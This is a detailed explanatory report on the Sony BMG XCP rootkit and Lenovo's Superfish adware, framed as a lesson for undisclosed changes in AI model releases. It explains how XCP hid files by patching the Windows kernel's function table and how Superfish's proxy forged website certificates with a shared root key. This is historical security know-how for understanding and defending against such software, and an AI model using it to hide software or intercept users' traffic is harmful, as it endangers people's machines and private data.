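# Hidden functions in official software: the Sony BMG rootkit, Lenovo's Superfish adware and what they imply for AI model releases

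## The two cases and the terms needed to follow them

In both the Sony BMG rootkit case and the Lenovo Superfish case, a well-known company sold a genuine product containing software that did things the company had not told buyers about. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, put copy-protection programs on music CDs, and in 2005 outsiders discovered that one of those programs hid itself on the computers of people who played the discs. In August 2014, Lenovo, one of the largest makers of personal computers, began selling laptops with an advertising program that intercepted the owner's web traffic, including encrypted pages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, charged both companies, and both settled.

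Sony BMG and Lenovo sold these products under their own names with the hidden software already in them, without any impostor or tampering in transit. The cases are therefore relevant to a newer situation, in which a developer alters how an AI model behaves and releases it under its own name without disclosing the change. Whether the reasoning against Sony BMG and Lenovo also applies there depends on what their products did and what buyers knew.

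### Sony BMG's discs

Digital rights management, or DRM, is software that limits how buyers can copy or use digital content. Sony BMG, a joint venture of Sony and Bertelsmann, used two DRM systems. First 4 Internet, a British company, made XCP (short for "extended copy protection"), and SunnComm, a company in Arizona, made MediaMax. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Sony BMG, a predecessor company first sold discs with MediaMax 3.0 in 2003. MediaMax 5.0 followed in January 2005 and XCP in April 2005. Both systems limited buyers to three copies of a disc. They had no effect on an ordinary stereo, which plays the music without running the software.

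XCP stood out because it installed a rootkit, which is software that hides chosen files and running programs while they stay on the machine. An operating system, such as Windows, manages a computer's hardware and gives other programs a platform to run on. Its core, the kernel, controls files, memory and devices directly, and other programs have to go through it. For example, a file browser lists a folder's contents by sending a request to the kernel and displaying the result. A rootkit alters such results to leave out what it is hiding.

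John Guarino, who ran a two-man computer consultancy in Manhattan, seems to have been the first person to trace the rootkit to a disc. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* recounts that he had been finding the same strangely named files on customers' machines all summer. On 30 September 2005, a day after buying a Sony BMG album, he found them on his own machine. He sent his logs to F-Secure, a Finnish security firm, which contacted Sony on 17 October. F-Secure's research director later recalled that First 4 Internet planned to release a version without the rootkit in 2006 and to give an uninstaller to customers who asked for one. It had no plan to replace the discs customers already had.

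Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist in Texas, discovered the rootkit independently while F-Secure was still holding back its public report. He found it on one of his own computers while testing a rootkit detector he had co-written, and published his analysis on his blog on 31 October 2005. Microsoft (2005) keeps the post in its archive, and Hettinga (2005), in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, forwarded the full text to a cryptography mailing list the same day.

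On 10 November the security company Symantec announced that it had found a virus that used XCP to hide itself, according to the *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2005), which Edwin Bonner and twelve other buyers brought against Sony BMG and its suppliers. The next day Sony BMG said it would stop making XCP discs. DW's *Sony BMG Recalls Copy-Protected CDs* (2005) reports that the company recalled unsold discs and offered exchanges on 16 November, though other accounts date parts of the announcement to the 14th or the 18th. By the following week, the attorney general of Texas and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, had both sued Sony BMG, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sony BMG Sued Over Anti-Piracy Software* reported.

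Private plaintiffs reached a tentative settlement before the end of the year, and a federal court approved it in May 2006. The FTC announced its own settlement on 30 January 2007, after a vote that BetaNews' *Sony BMG Settles FTC Rootkit Case* (2007) reports as 5–0. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) made the terms final on 28 June 2007.

### How many discs

Published counts of the discs differ by millions. The FTC put sales at about 3 million XCP discs, 8.4 million with MediaMax 3.0 and 5.7 million with MediaMax 5.0. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, a technical study of the software by the Princeton computer scientists Halderman and Felten, gives figures of more than 4.7 million XCP discs and over 20 million MediaMax discs.

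Most of the gap arises because some figures are for discs manufactured or shipped and others are for discs sold. Halderman and Felten took their figures from a lawsuit, and EFF's *Class Action Complaint*, filed in November 2005, refers to over 20 million CDs "sold to the general public". A few weeks later, Bonner and the other plaintiffs said instead that Sony BMG had *manufactured* more than 20 million MediaMax discs. The 4.7 million figure for XCP matches one that Sony BMG gave out, and CDRinfo's *Sony Recalls 'Rootkit' CDs* (2005) reports it as the number shipped, with 2.1 million of those sold. The difference is largest in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006), which gives about 6.6 million XCP discs manufactured and about 3 million bought.

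| Source | What it counts | XCP | MediaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Sold | About 3 million | 8.4 million (3.0) and 5.7 million (5.0) |
| California Attorney General | Manufactured | About 6.6 million | Over 6 million (5.0 only) |
| *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* | Manufactured | Over 5 million | Over 20 million |
| CDRinfo, from Sony BMG | Shipped | Over 4.7 million | No figure |
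| CDRinfo, from Sony BMG | Sold | Over 2.1 million | No figure |

One discrepancy remains in the number of XCP discs sold. Sony BMG reported 2.1 million in November 2005, but both government complaints later put the number near 3 million. Some shops were still selling the discs in late November, when investigators for New York's attorney general found them on shelves. But shops are unlikely to have sold about 900,000 more during a recall, so the company's early figure was probably incomplete.

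Sales figures are the right ones for judging harm to buyers, because unsold discs affected no one's computer. According to the FTC, Sony BMG sold about 17 million discs with DRM software, and fewer than one in five carried the rootkit that gave the case its name. The number of affected computers differs from the number of discs sold, because some buyers only ever used a stereo and others played several of the discs on one machine. Nobody has a good count of those computers, but Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher in Seattle, searched the internet for traces of the rootkit and found evidence of hundreds of thousands of affected systems, perhaps millions, in 131 countries.

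### Lenovo's laptops

Adware is software that shows advertisements to a computer's user. The adware on Lenovo's laptops was VisualDiscovery, often called Superfish after the Californian company that made it. It advertised products that resembled the ones the user was viewing online. In an example from the FTC's *Complaint* against Lenovo, when someone browsing owl pendants on Amazon moved the cursor over a picture, VisualDiscovery opened a pop-up over the page showing similar pendants from Superfish's retail partners.

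Lenovo wanted those pop-ups to work in any browser the owner might install, and Superfish made them appear on encrypted pages too. When a browser connects to an encrypted page, whose address begins with "https", the site presents a website certificate, an electronic credential that the browser checks before it treats the connection as private. A valid certificate proves that the browser has reached the real bank or shop and not an impostor. If the check fails, the browser warns the user.

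Browsers accept a certificate if it was signed with a key that matches one of the root certificates stored on the computer. VisualDiscovery added its own root certificate, which let it intercept, read and re-encrypt the traffic between the browser and every site without triggering a warning. Security specialists call a program or person in that position a man-in-the-middle.

Lenovo started selling the laptops in the United States in August 2014, though people often date the affair to 2015, when it became public. In September 2014 a security researcher told the company about problems with how VisualDiscovery handled encrypted sites. In December Lenovo began installing a second version, which left encrypted sites alone and had no root certificate. But it didn't update the laptops that had the original version, and it kept shipping them. First 4 Internet had responded to a private warning in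 a similar way in the autumn of 2005, improving later copies of its software but leaving earlier customers with the version they had.

Security researchers published the flaws on 19 February 2015. The next day US-CERT, the federal government's computer-emergency team, issued a public warning. At about the same time Lenovo stopped shipping laptops with the program, but shops were still selling some of them, including machines with the original version, as late as June. On 5 September 2017 the FTC (2017) announced that Lenovo had agreed to settle with the agency and 32 state attorneys general.

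The FTC counted over 750,000 people in the United States who bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery on it, more than half of them with the original version. Comparing that figure with Sony BMG's 17 million discs understates Lenovo's reach. A disc affected a computer only if someone put it in the drive, whereas VisualDiscovery came preinstalled and ran in the background without the owner starting it.

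### The FTC and Section 5

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The section doesn't mention software, but the FTC used it to charge both Sony BMG, over its music discs, and Lenovo, over its laptops, with unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

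Neither charge came to trial. The FTC's commissioners issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and the company can settle by signing a consent order. The FTC invites public comment for 30 days and then decides whether to make the order final. A final order has the force of law over the company's future conduct. Sony BMG's agreement stated that the company did not admit to a violation or to the facts alleged, except those that gave the FTC jurisdiction.

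The FTC's accounts of the two companies are therefore allegations. This hardly matters for the technical details of the Sony BMG software, because Russinovich and the Princeton researchers analyzed it themselves and reached the same findings. It matters more for events inside Lenovo, such as what Superfish told the company and when, because that account rests on the FTC's investigation, which Lenovo never contested before a judge.

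### Authenticity and disclosure

Authenticity is whether software really came from the vendor, and disclosure is whether the vendor told the buyer what the software does. A reliable shop, an unbroken seal or a digital certificate can establish authenticity, but not disclosure.

Russinovich's experience shows how easily the two are confused. The rootkit puzzled him because he was careful and would "only install software from reputable sources". He was right about the source. He had bought the CD, a country album by the Van Zant brothers, from Amazon, and most of the hidden files had First 4 Internet's name in their version information. The software would have passed every test of authenticity as Sony BMG's. He conceded that he would have known about the copy protection if he had read Amazon's page more closely, but he found no mention in the licence he had accepted on screen that he was agreeing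 to software he could not uninstall. In a second post four days later, Microsoft's *More on Sony* (2005), he put disclosure at the core of the story.

A website certificate establishes only authenticity. It can show that a page comes from the bank, but not what the bank does with the customer's data. In the Lenovo case, VisualDiscovery damaged that check for every site its users visited, even though the program itself was authentic, since Lenovo had ordered it, had it customised and installed it. Lenovo told buyers nothing about the program before the sale. Afterwards, a single pop-up invited them to "explore shopping" without mentioning the interception.

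The official source of a product is the company entitled to publish it, whoever wrote the code. Large companies have reputations to lose, so a product's origin is some evidence of what it does, but it is weak evidence about functions the company never examined. Halderman and Felten agree that a record label has a valuable brand and ought to be cautious, but they note that the start-up that writes its DRM software has little reputation at stake and more appetite for risk, and that the label may not know in detail what the start-up has built. Similarly, the FTC alleged that Superfish warned Lenovo that antivirus companies might flag or block a component of VisualDiscovery, and that Lenovo approved the component without asking anything further.

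Failures of disclosure also differ in depth. XCP had a hidden presence, meaning that an ordinary user could not see that the program was on the machine. VisualDiscovery had a hidden function. It had no desktop icon or Start menu entry, but anyone who opened the Windows Control Panel could find it there under its own name. A user could recognise it as the shopping helper from the pop-up and still not know that it was decrypting her email.

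## How the Sony BMG software hid itself

An owner who opened the folder containing XCP would not see the software listed there. This made it harder to find than the many programs that go unnoticed because nobody looks for them or recognizes their names.

First 4 Internet had a practical reason to hide XCP, since buyers would want to remove it. A CD has to play in ordinary stereos, so a record company can't encrypt the music on it, and computers can read it too. In *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*, the Princeton researchers Felten and Halderman argue that effective protection therefore has to come from software on the buyer's own computer that interferes with copying. The buyer gains nothing from such software, so its designer has to get it installed on the computers of people who don't want it and then keep them from removing it. Writers of spyware, which gathers information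 about people without telling them, face the same two problems. Felten and Halderman think this is why First 4 Internet and its rival SunnComm both ended up using spyware's methods.

### From the disc to the CD drive

XCP got onto computers through autorun, a Windows feature. As Halderman and Felten describe it, Windows checked a newly inserted disc for a file named `autorun.inf` and carried out the commands in it. On an XCP disc, these commands launched an installer, which displayed a licence agreement and asked the user to accept or decline. The user could copy the music before answering, so the installer also kept checking the running programs against a list of nearly 200 copying programs. If it found one, it gave the user 30 seconds to close it before ejecting the disc. If the user declined the licence, the installer also ejected the disc and XCP installed nothing, whereas MediaMax left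 files behind even after a refusal.

XCP depended on autorun, which was unreliable. Macs and Linux machines had no such feature, and a Windows user could block it by holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc. But once XCP had been installed from any album, its drivers stayed on the machine and checked every disc put into the drive.

A driver is a program through which Windows controls a device. A filter driver sits directly above or below another driver, where it can see and change what passes between them. XCP attached one filter driver, `crater.sys`, to the CD drive and another, `cor.sys`, to the channel connecting the drive to the rest of the computer. When another program tried to read the music on an XCP disc, the filter drivers replaced the audio with random noise. XCP's own player reached the real music by a private route that the drivers left open.

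So far this is copy protection of an intrusive kind, and none of it conceals anything. A separate driver did that.

### The cloaking driver

The cloaking driver, called Aries, loaded early each time the computer started. It hid things by changing a table in the Windows kernel. Each row of this table holds the address of a function that does one basic job, such as listing a folder. When a program requests that job, the kernel runs the function at that address. A driver can replace the address with that of its own function, so that every program's request for that job goes to the driver first.

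The technique isn't malicious in itself, and Russinovich and a colleague had used it in 1996 for a tool that monitored Windows. Aries used it to alter the four functions that list the contents of folders, open or create files, report running processes, and list keys in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. According to Halderman and Felten, it also intercepted a fifth function but left its behaviour unchanged. The altered functions hid any file, process or registry key whose name began with `$sys$`, as the names of most XCP components did.

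Suppose a folder contains three files, `letter.doc`, `budget.xls` and `$sys$notepad.exe`, and the owner opens it in the Windows file browser. The browser requests the folder's contents from the kernel. On a clean machine, the table directs the request to Windows' own function, which returns all three names. On a machine with XCP, the same row of the table directs it to Aries, which checks the name of the program that made the request. If that name begins with `$sys$`, Aries returns the full list, because XCP's own processes needed an accurate view of the system. The file browser's name doesn't, so Aries removes `$sys$notepad.exe` from the list and returns the other two names. The browser shows two files, with no gap or error message. The hidden file is still on the disk and can still run.

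Russinovich did almost exactly this as a test. In the post that Hettinga forwarded, he describes copying the Notepad program, naming the copy `$sys$notepad.exe` and watching it disappear. He also found that the cloak removed names from lists but did not lock anything, so he could still enter XCP's hidden folder by typing its name at a command prompt, and could open most of the files inside.

XCP's components also had names and descriptions that disguised them from anyone who found them. Its main background service was described as "Plug and Play Device Manager", which sounds like a standard part of Windows, and Russinovich took this as an attempt to mislead. Aries itself was labelled "Network Control Manager", according to the second of his posts that Microsoft keeps. XCP scrambled its record of how many copies of each disc the buyer could still make, and stored the key in a registry entry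 called "ClassID". Halderman and Felten say First 4 Internet chose that name to confuse investigators.

### How Russinovich found it, and what happened when he deleted it

RootkitRevealer, the tool Russinovich was testing, makes two lists of the files on a machine. It gets the first through the Windows functions that any program would use. It gets the second by reading the disk directly, which bypasses the functions a rootkit is likely to have altered. If a file appears only in the second list, somebody has probably hidden it. Because the method looks for this mismatch, it needs no prior knowledge of the rootkit, but it would not have detected a program left in plain view under an ordinary name.

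On Russinovich's computer, the comparison revealed a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden application. Two other diagnostic tools, which show what is running and what starts with the computer, found nothing. He then used a debugger to inspect the kernel's table. Every address in it should point into the kernel, but several pointed into Aries. He disassembled the driver to see what it did and then rebooted, which stopped the hiding and let him see everything that had been hidden.

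He found the name of the maker, First 4 Internet, inside the files, learned that the company sold copy protection, and connected it to his Van Zant CD. When he played the CD, the hidden service began using more of the processor. After he closed the player, the service still used one or two per cent because it was examining every running program every two seconds. An ordinary owner might have noticed a slightly slower computer, but would have had no way to find the cause.

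Russinovich then deleted the drivers and their main registry entries, stopped the service and restarted the computer. His CD drive had vanished because he had removed the filter driver `crater.sys` but not the registry entry telling Windows to load it with the drive. If a filter's file is missing, Windows doesn't start the device at all. To repair the damage, he had to find and delete the remaining entries, which required another specialist tool because Windows reserved them for its own system account. Halderman and Felten point out that the same mistake with the other filter driver could keep the computer from starting.

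Most people who discovered the files would try to delete them, and doing so broke the machine. Automatic tools could do the same damage. A commenter on the Princeton researchers' blog reported losing his CD and DVD drives after he let a test version of Microsoft's antispyware program delete XCP.

### Other programs under the cloak

Aries checked only the first characters of a name and could not identify whether First 4 Internet had written the program, so anyone who knew the prefix could use the cloak. According to MIT Technology Review, F-Secure's staff had worked this out before they contacted Sony in October 2005, and it troubled them more than the hidden copy protection did.

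XCP's cloaking was most useful to attackers with limited access to a computer. Only a program running inside the kernel can alter the kernel's table, and only a user with administrator-level rights can normally install such a program. A malicious program that arrived through an account with fewer rights could not have hidden itself from the computer's administrator, but on a machine with XCP it could hide by changing its own name.

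The makers of the online game World of Warcraft checked players' computers for cheating software, and the first known use of the cloak, which Russinovich reported by 4 November, was to defeat that check. Six days later, Symantec announced a virus that hid behind XCP. Halderman and Felten (2006) count at least two Trojan horses (malicious programs that pose as harmless ones) that exploited the prefix outside the laboratory. The known harm was small. According to The Register's *Sony DRM uninstaller 'worse than rootkit'* (2005), several variants had appeared by mid-November, but coding errors had kept all of them from being very successful.

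Aries also made computers less stable. Windows functions check the data that programs pass to them and return an error if it is invalid. The replacements in Aries checked less carefully. In a post of 6 November, archived by Microsoft (2005), Russinovich describes using a program he had written to feed random invalid data to Windows, which returned errors on an ordinary system but crashed on one with XCP. Halderman and Felten found the same weakness, though they did not think an attacker could use it to run code. Because the driver was hidden, the owner of a crashing machine would be unable to link the fault to a music CD or check for a newer version of the driver.

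XCP was altering Microsoft's product, but the company took two weeks to act. In *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit*, Schneier (2005) criticised Microsoft for waiting until 13 November to announce that its security tools would detect and remove XCP's cloaking component.

### What the player sent to Sony

XCP's player opened in plain view when someone inserted a disc, and it showed album art while the music played. Russinovich recorded its network traffic after a reader of his blog said that it was contacting Sony. He saw the player send a Sony web server a request containing the number 668, which he took to be his CD's identifier. The server returned the date on which a particular file had last changed, apparently so that the player could tell whether it needed new artwork or lyrics.

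First 4 Internet replied that the player was only looking for a new banner to display, that the communication was "one-way", and that nobody collected information about the customer. Russinovich answered that the communication could not be one-way, because a request is itself a message. A web server receives the address of the computer making the request and can log it with the time, and here the request also identified the album. Felten and Halderman agree with him that Sony could have recorded who played which disc and when. Russinovich doubted that Sony was using the data, and no published evidence shows that it was. But the licence did not mention that the player contacted Sony, and Sony executives had denied that it did.

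The XCP player was a visible program with a hidden function that generated network traffic. Aries played no role in this function. Anyone with a free network monitor could have seen the traffic, but a listener looking at the player had no reason to suspect it.

### Getting rid of XCP

Russinovich found no entry for XCP in the Windows list of installed programs, no removal tool on the disc and no instructions on First 4 Internet's website. But the company's chief executive, Matthew Gilliat-Smith, said that the software and the CD's documentation both pointed to uninstall instructions on Sony's site, according to InternetNews' *Digging Out Sony's DRM Rootkit*. Even if he was right, the instructions would have helped only people who knew they had something to uninstall.

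Sony BMG first responded to the publicity with a patch that removed the cloak but left the copy protection in place. The patch also installed new versions of the other XCP components, which the download page did not mention at first. It carried a small risk of crashing Windows, because it switched Aries off while Windows was running. Windows might pause a program that had called one of the altered functions and was executing Aries' code. If the patch removed Aries from memory during the pause, the program would resume at a place where the code no longer existed, and Windows would crash. First 4 Internet dismissed this as "pure conjecture". Russinovich had explained the flaw in his first post, before the patch came out. The safe alternative was to set Windows not to load Aries at the next startup, and then restart.

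Removing XCP altogether took longer. Microsoft's *Sony* (2005), the archived copy of Russinovich's post of 9 November, describes the procedure. The user had to find a link among the frequently asked questions on Sony's support site and fill in a form with an email address and details of the purchase. The emailed reply contained a case number, an instruction to install the patch, and a link to a second form for those who still wanted to uninstall. The second form required an ActiveX control, a small program that a web page can run inside Internet Explorer, and asked the user for a reason. Sony BMG's staff then emailed a personal link, which expired after a week.

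The link also worked on only one computer. Russinovich found that the control calculated a signature from the machine's hardware and sent it to Sony, whose site refused to run the uninstaller on any machine with a different signature. A business with XCP on thirty computers would have had to apply thirty times. Someone who removed XCP, then played another XCP disc and accepted the licence again, had to apply again to remove it.

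First 4 Internet said it needed an email address to send the uninstaller, and that Sony BMG used the addresses for nothing else. That does not explain why the company could not offer the uninstaller as an ordinary download, as it did the patch. Halderman and Felten see little reason for the procedure except to discourage people from removing the software. They also give a commercial motive for it. Software already on a customer's computer could control other record labels' discs too, so every removal made First 4 Internet's product slightly less attractive to its next client.

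The uninstall procedure turned out to be more dangerous than the cloak. The control from the second form, CodeSupport, could download a program from the internet and run it, which is how it was meant to deliver the uninstaller. A Finnish researcher, Matti Nikki, noticed that any web page could send commands to CodeSupport, and that it was still on the computer afterwards. In mid-November, Halderman and Felten explained in *Sony's Web-Based Uninstaller Opens a Big Security Hole; Sony to Recall Discs* that CodeSupport did not check where a program came from. A hostile page could make it download a program from the attacker's server and run it without warning the user. They confirmed this with a harmless demonstration, and the only obstacle was working out the unusual file format that CodeSupport expected.

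People who had only requested the uninstaller had the security hole, because CodeSupport came with the second form. The hole also affected people who had installed an early web-based version of the patch. Completing the removal deleted XCP but left CodeSupport in place, as the researchers confirmed in a further post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre. The customers at risk were therefore those who had followed the news and tried to protect themselves. By 17 November, The Register was reporting that hostile websites were trying to use CodeSupport to take over computers.

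SunnComm's first web-based uninstaller for MediaMax had the same flaw, although a different company had written it. Halderman and Felten call this an unfortunate coincidence, but they trace it to both companies' use of a web control to deliver their uninstallers. An ordinary download would not have created the hole, but the companies probably chose a web control so they could change or withdraw the uninstallers later.

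### The dispute over the word "rootkit"

First 4 Internet objected to the word "rootkit", and it had some support. Tom's Hardware's *Sony BMG copy protection may be stealthy, but is it a "rootkit?"* accepted Russinovich's technical findings and criticized the concealment, but argued that a rootkit both hides itself and opens a line of communication to a remote computer, often through a channel that nobody monitors. XCP apparently only hid itself. The article warned that loose accusations would weaken the sound arguments against DRM.

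Gilliat-Smith said much the same in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *Sony BMG's DRM provider does not rule out future use of stealth*. He said that XCP was neither malware nor spyware, and that it was not rootkit technology "in its entirety". He added that a newer version without the cloaking already existed when Russinovich published. He promised to give up the method Russinovich had found, but would not promise to give up stealth in general.

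By then Russinovich had shown that the player contacted a Sony server, and the interviewer noted that XCP as a whole now also met the stricter definition. This reply is weak. The remote connection in that definition matters because it lets an intruder control the machine or take things from it, and the player only fetched a banner and revealed an album number. CodeSupport comes much closer, since it let strangers run programs on the user's computer, and one commenter on the Princeton blog argued that the uninstaller deserved to be called a rootkit more than XCP did. But no one had planned CodeSupport's flaw as a way in.

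Russinovich gave a better answer in his original post, where he defined rootkits by cloaking alone, as software that hides files, registry keys and other objects from diagnostic and security software. Aries fits that definition exactly, and Gilliat-Smith himself spoke of "the cloaking technology". The cloaking also left computers open to the Trojans, and it gave owners a false list of what was on their machines, whether or not a rootkit must also involve a remote connection.

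Schneier's view was that only its corporate origin made this rootkit legitimate. One could argue that rootkits conceal intruders and that Sony BMG wasn't one, because it was a legitimate company whose licence the user had accepted, but people would have called the same driver an attack if a criminal had distributed it.

Sony BMG's public response avoided the technical question. Thomas Hesse, who ran its global digital business, said in a broadcast interview that most people did not even know what a rootkit was, "so why should they care about it?" Readers shared the remark in the comments under Russinovich's second post. Most people probably didn't know the term, but they could still care whether their computers crashed or whether a virus could hide on them, and the cloak made it harder for them to learn that either problem was connected to a CD. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims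 at pirates* reports that First 4 Internet conceded a security risk but called it "theoretical". That description was no longer tenable once Symantec had announced the virus.

### Deliberate hiding and mere obscurity

Windows hides some of its own files so that beginners don't damage them. Felten and Halderman accept this kind of hiding as superficial, because an administrator can still see what is installed and running. Their distinction suggests a workable test, which is whether the normal tools show an administrator accurately what is on the machine. XCP failed this test, whereas obscure or badly documented software passes it even if the administrator has trouble understanding the software.

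The test separates several things that people confused in 2005. The vanishing CD drive was a case of obscurity. Windows treats every filter driver this way, and it offered no convenient way to remove one. First 4 Internet was at fault for providing no safe uninstaller and no warning, but nothing indicates that it meant the drive to vanish. MediaMax is more of a borderline case because its driver did not appear in the normal Windows screen for managing drivers, but it had no rootkit, and a single command could stop the driver. The uninstall procedure was open obstruction.

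Aries rewrote the kernel's table solely to conceal files and programs, which took deliberate work and could not have resulted from neglect. XCP did not need the concealment to block copying, and Sony BMG's own patch removed it while keeping the copy protection. The programmers also exempted XCP's own processes from the concealment, which shows they knew every other program was getting a false list. Halderman and Felten conclude that there can be little question the rootkit was deliberate.

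First 4 Internet more or less agreed, saying in a news story quoted by Princeton's CITP that the cloak was there to make the copy protection harder to hack. That purpose is understandable, and it concerns people trying to copy music illegally. But Aries could not distinguish them from an owner trying to find out why her computer had crashed, so it hid the software from both.

It is less certain how much of this Sony BMG intended. Halderman and Felten attribute the choice to First 4 Internet, and to the record company only by extension. If Sony BMG was unaware at first, it must have known by the middle of October, when F-Secure got in touch. F-Secure's research director, Santeri Kangas, later said that Sony BMG "wanted to keep the problem quiet". Pollstar reports that Sony BMG disputes this and says it planned to distribute a patch as soon as possible. The discs stayed on sale in the meantime.

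## How the Superfish software on Lenovo laptops read encrypted traffic

Unlike XCP, VisualDiscovery was visible in the normal Windows tools. But a list of installed programs gives only their names, so owners could not learn from it that VisualDiscovery had a hidden function, which was to intercept the connections between the browser and every website they visited.

Superfish's visible function gave owners little reason to investigate further. A program that shows ads for owl pendants to someone viewing similar ones has to see the page on the shopping site, but it has no obvious need to see a bank statement or an email from a doctor.

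VisualDiscovery could see both because Lenovo wanted the pop-ups to work in every browser. According to the FTC, Superfish had to change how its existing program, WindowShopper, delivered advertisements. Superfish used a tool from another company, Komodia, that intercepted traffic outside the browser, so it worked whichever browser the owner chose. EFF's *Further Evidence of Lenovo Breaking HTTPS Security on its Laptops* (2015) calls this design amateurish and suggests a browser extension, an add-on that runs inside one browser, as a safer but still risky alternative. But an extension works only in the browser it was made for, so it would not easily have met Lenovo's demand.

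### A visit to a bank on an ordinary laptop

When someone visits a bank's website on an ordinary laptop, the bank's server sends a certificate containing the bank's domain name and a public key. The bank keeps the matching private key secret. Anyone can use the public key to check that the server holds the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A certificate authority, a company that confirms who controls a domain, has signed the certificate with its own private key.

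The browser then checks that the name on the certificate matches the address the owner typed and that the certificate has not expired. It also checks that the signature leads back to a root certificate in the root store, the computer's list of authorities that the browser accepts. If the certificate passes, the browser and the server agree on a secret key for the visit and use it to encrypt whatever they exchange. The owner's password is readable in the browser and on the bank's server, but a café that provides the Wi-Fi carries only encrypted data.

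### The same visit with VisualDiscovery

On an affected laptop, VisualDiscovery ran as a local proxy, a program that relays traffic for other programs on the same machine. In *Komodia/Superfish SSL Validation is broken*, Filippo Valsorda explains how the Komodia tool inside VisualDiscovery worked. When the browser tried to connect to a bank, the proxy intercepted the request and opened its own connection to the bank, which sent its genuine certificate to the proxy instead of the browser.

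The proxy made a near-exact copy of that certificate. It kept the bank's name, substituted a different public key, and signed the copy with the private key for Superfish's root certificate. It then sent the copy to the browser as if it came from the bank.

The copy of the bank's certificate passed the browser's usual checks because it carried the bank's name and its signature led back to a root certificate that VisualDiscovery had added to the root store. Marc Rogers (2015), in *Lenovo installs adware on customer laptops and compromises all SSL*, points out that this root certificate had the same authority on the machine as Microsoft's.

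The browser now had an encrypted connection to the proxy, and the proxy had another to the bank. When the owner typed a password, the browser encrypted it and sent it to the proxy. The proxy decrypted it, encrypted it again with the key it shared with the bank, and passed it on. The bank's reply came back the same way. On a shopping site, the software could add advertising to the page before it reached the browser. The proxy ran on the laptop, so Superfish did not need to route anyone's banking through its own servers.

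| | Ordinary laptop | Laptop with the original VisualDiscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Who presents a certificate to the browser | The bank | VisualDiscovery |
| Whose key signed that certificate | A certificate authority's | Superfish's |
| What checks the bank's own certificate | The browser | VisualDiscovery |
| Where the password is readable | Browser and bank | Browser, VisualDiscovery and bank |
| What the owner sees | A padlock and no warning | A padlock and no warning |

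Next TV's *Lenovo Settles FTC Pop-Up Ad Software Complaint* reports that Maureen Ohlhausen, the FTC's acting chairman when it settled with Lenovo, compared the interception to opening someone's letter, reading it, resealing it and putting it back in the mailbox. An owner could have discovered the interception by opening the certificate's details, but few people do that when the browser shows no sign of trouble. Rogers published a photograph of an affected laptop on which the certificate for Bank of America's site came from Superfish.

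The technique was not new. EFF notes that corporate IT departments often add a root certificate to read their employees' encrypted traffic. In those cases the organisation that owns the computers has chosen to intercept the traffic, but Lenovo's customers owned their laptops and had not chosen this.

Superfish's software probably added its root certificate to Firefox as well as to Windows, although some people thought Firefox users were safe because the browser keeps its own root store and ignores the one in Windows. EFF's Decentralized SSL Observatory, which collects website certificates from Firefox users who run an EFF add-on, had received 44,000 certificates made by Superfish's software, with reports as early as October 2014. The figure is a poor guide to the number of laptops, because the software made certificates for each site an owner visited. EFF concluded that either the software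 had added its root certificate to Firefox or Firefox users had been clicking through a great many warnings. CERT Coordination Center's *Komodia Redirector with SSL Digestor fails to properly validate SSL* (2015), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes Komodia's tool as installing root certificates in browsers' own stores.

### A faulty check of the real certificate

Because VisualDiscovery intercepted connections, it was responsible for checking websites' certificates, which the browser normally does. The browser could see only the proxy's copy of a certificate, so only the proxy could detect an impostor posing as a bank. Rogers wrote on 19 February 2015 that the software did not appear to check certificates at all. Valsorda found that it did check them but handled failures badly.

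When a site's certificate failed the check, the proxy still signed a copy of it, but added "verify_fail" to the front of the domain name on the copy. The name then no longer matched the site's address, so the browser warned about the mismatch rather than the original problem with the certificate.

However, a certificate can also list alternative names, which are further domains that it covers. The proxy copied this list unchanged. An attacker could therefore make a certificate for free, without going to any authority, and put the bank's domain on the list. On an ordinary laptop, the browser would reject this certificate because no authority had signed it. On an affected laptop, the proxy altered the main name and signed the copy with Superfish's key. The browser then found the bank's domain on the list, accepted the signature and showed a green padlock.

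To use this flaw, an attacker had to control part of the network between the laptop and the bank, for example by running a Wi-Fi hotspot. The attacker did not need to have Superfish's private key or know which program was on the laptop. The same attack worked against other products that used Komodia's tool, and the CERT Coordination Center lists twelve affected vendors, including makers of parental-control and antivirus software.

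Valsorda concluded that nobody should write intercepting proxies, because they are "impossible to write correctly". One company's failure doesn't prove that, but any such proxy replaces the browser's certificate check with its own, and EFF said that checking certificates is complicated and easy to get wrong. Browser makers have years of experience with these checks, while Superfish's aim was to sell products through ads.

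### One private key on every laptop

The other flaw was that Superfish kept the private key for its root certificate on the laptop, because its proxy needed it to sign certificates while the owner was browsing. Anyone who had that key could sign a certificate for any website, and every affected laptop would accept it. Certificate authorities guard such keys closely for this reason.

Superfish used the same certificate and key on every laptop, and all 44,000 certificates in EFF's collection led back to the same root. Virus Bulletin's *Lenovo laptops pre-installed with software that adds its own root CA certificate* (2015) points out that if each laptop had created its own key, a key stolen from one would have been useless against the others. Separate keys were a practical option, since a reader of Robert Graham's security blog remarked that the antivirus program Avast already used them.

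Graham explained how he got the key in Errata Security's *Extracting the SuperFish certificate* (2015), published on 19 February. VisualDiscovery was scrambled on disk and unscrambled itself when it ran. Graham let it infect his machine rather than taking the more careful approach of stopping it in a debugger just after it had unscrambled itself. He copied its memory to a file using a tool by Mark Russinovich, who had found the Sony BMG rootkit. He then extracted the readable text from the file, searched it for "PRIVATE KEY", and found the key in several places.

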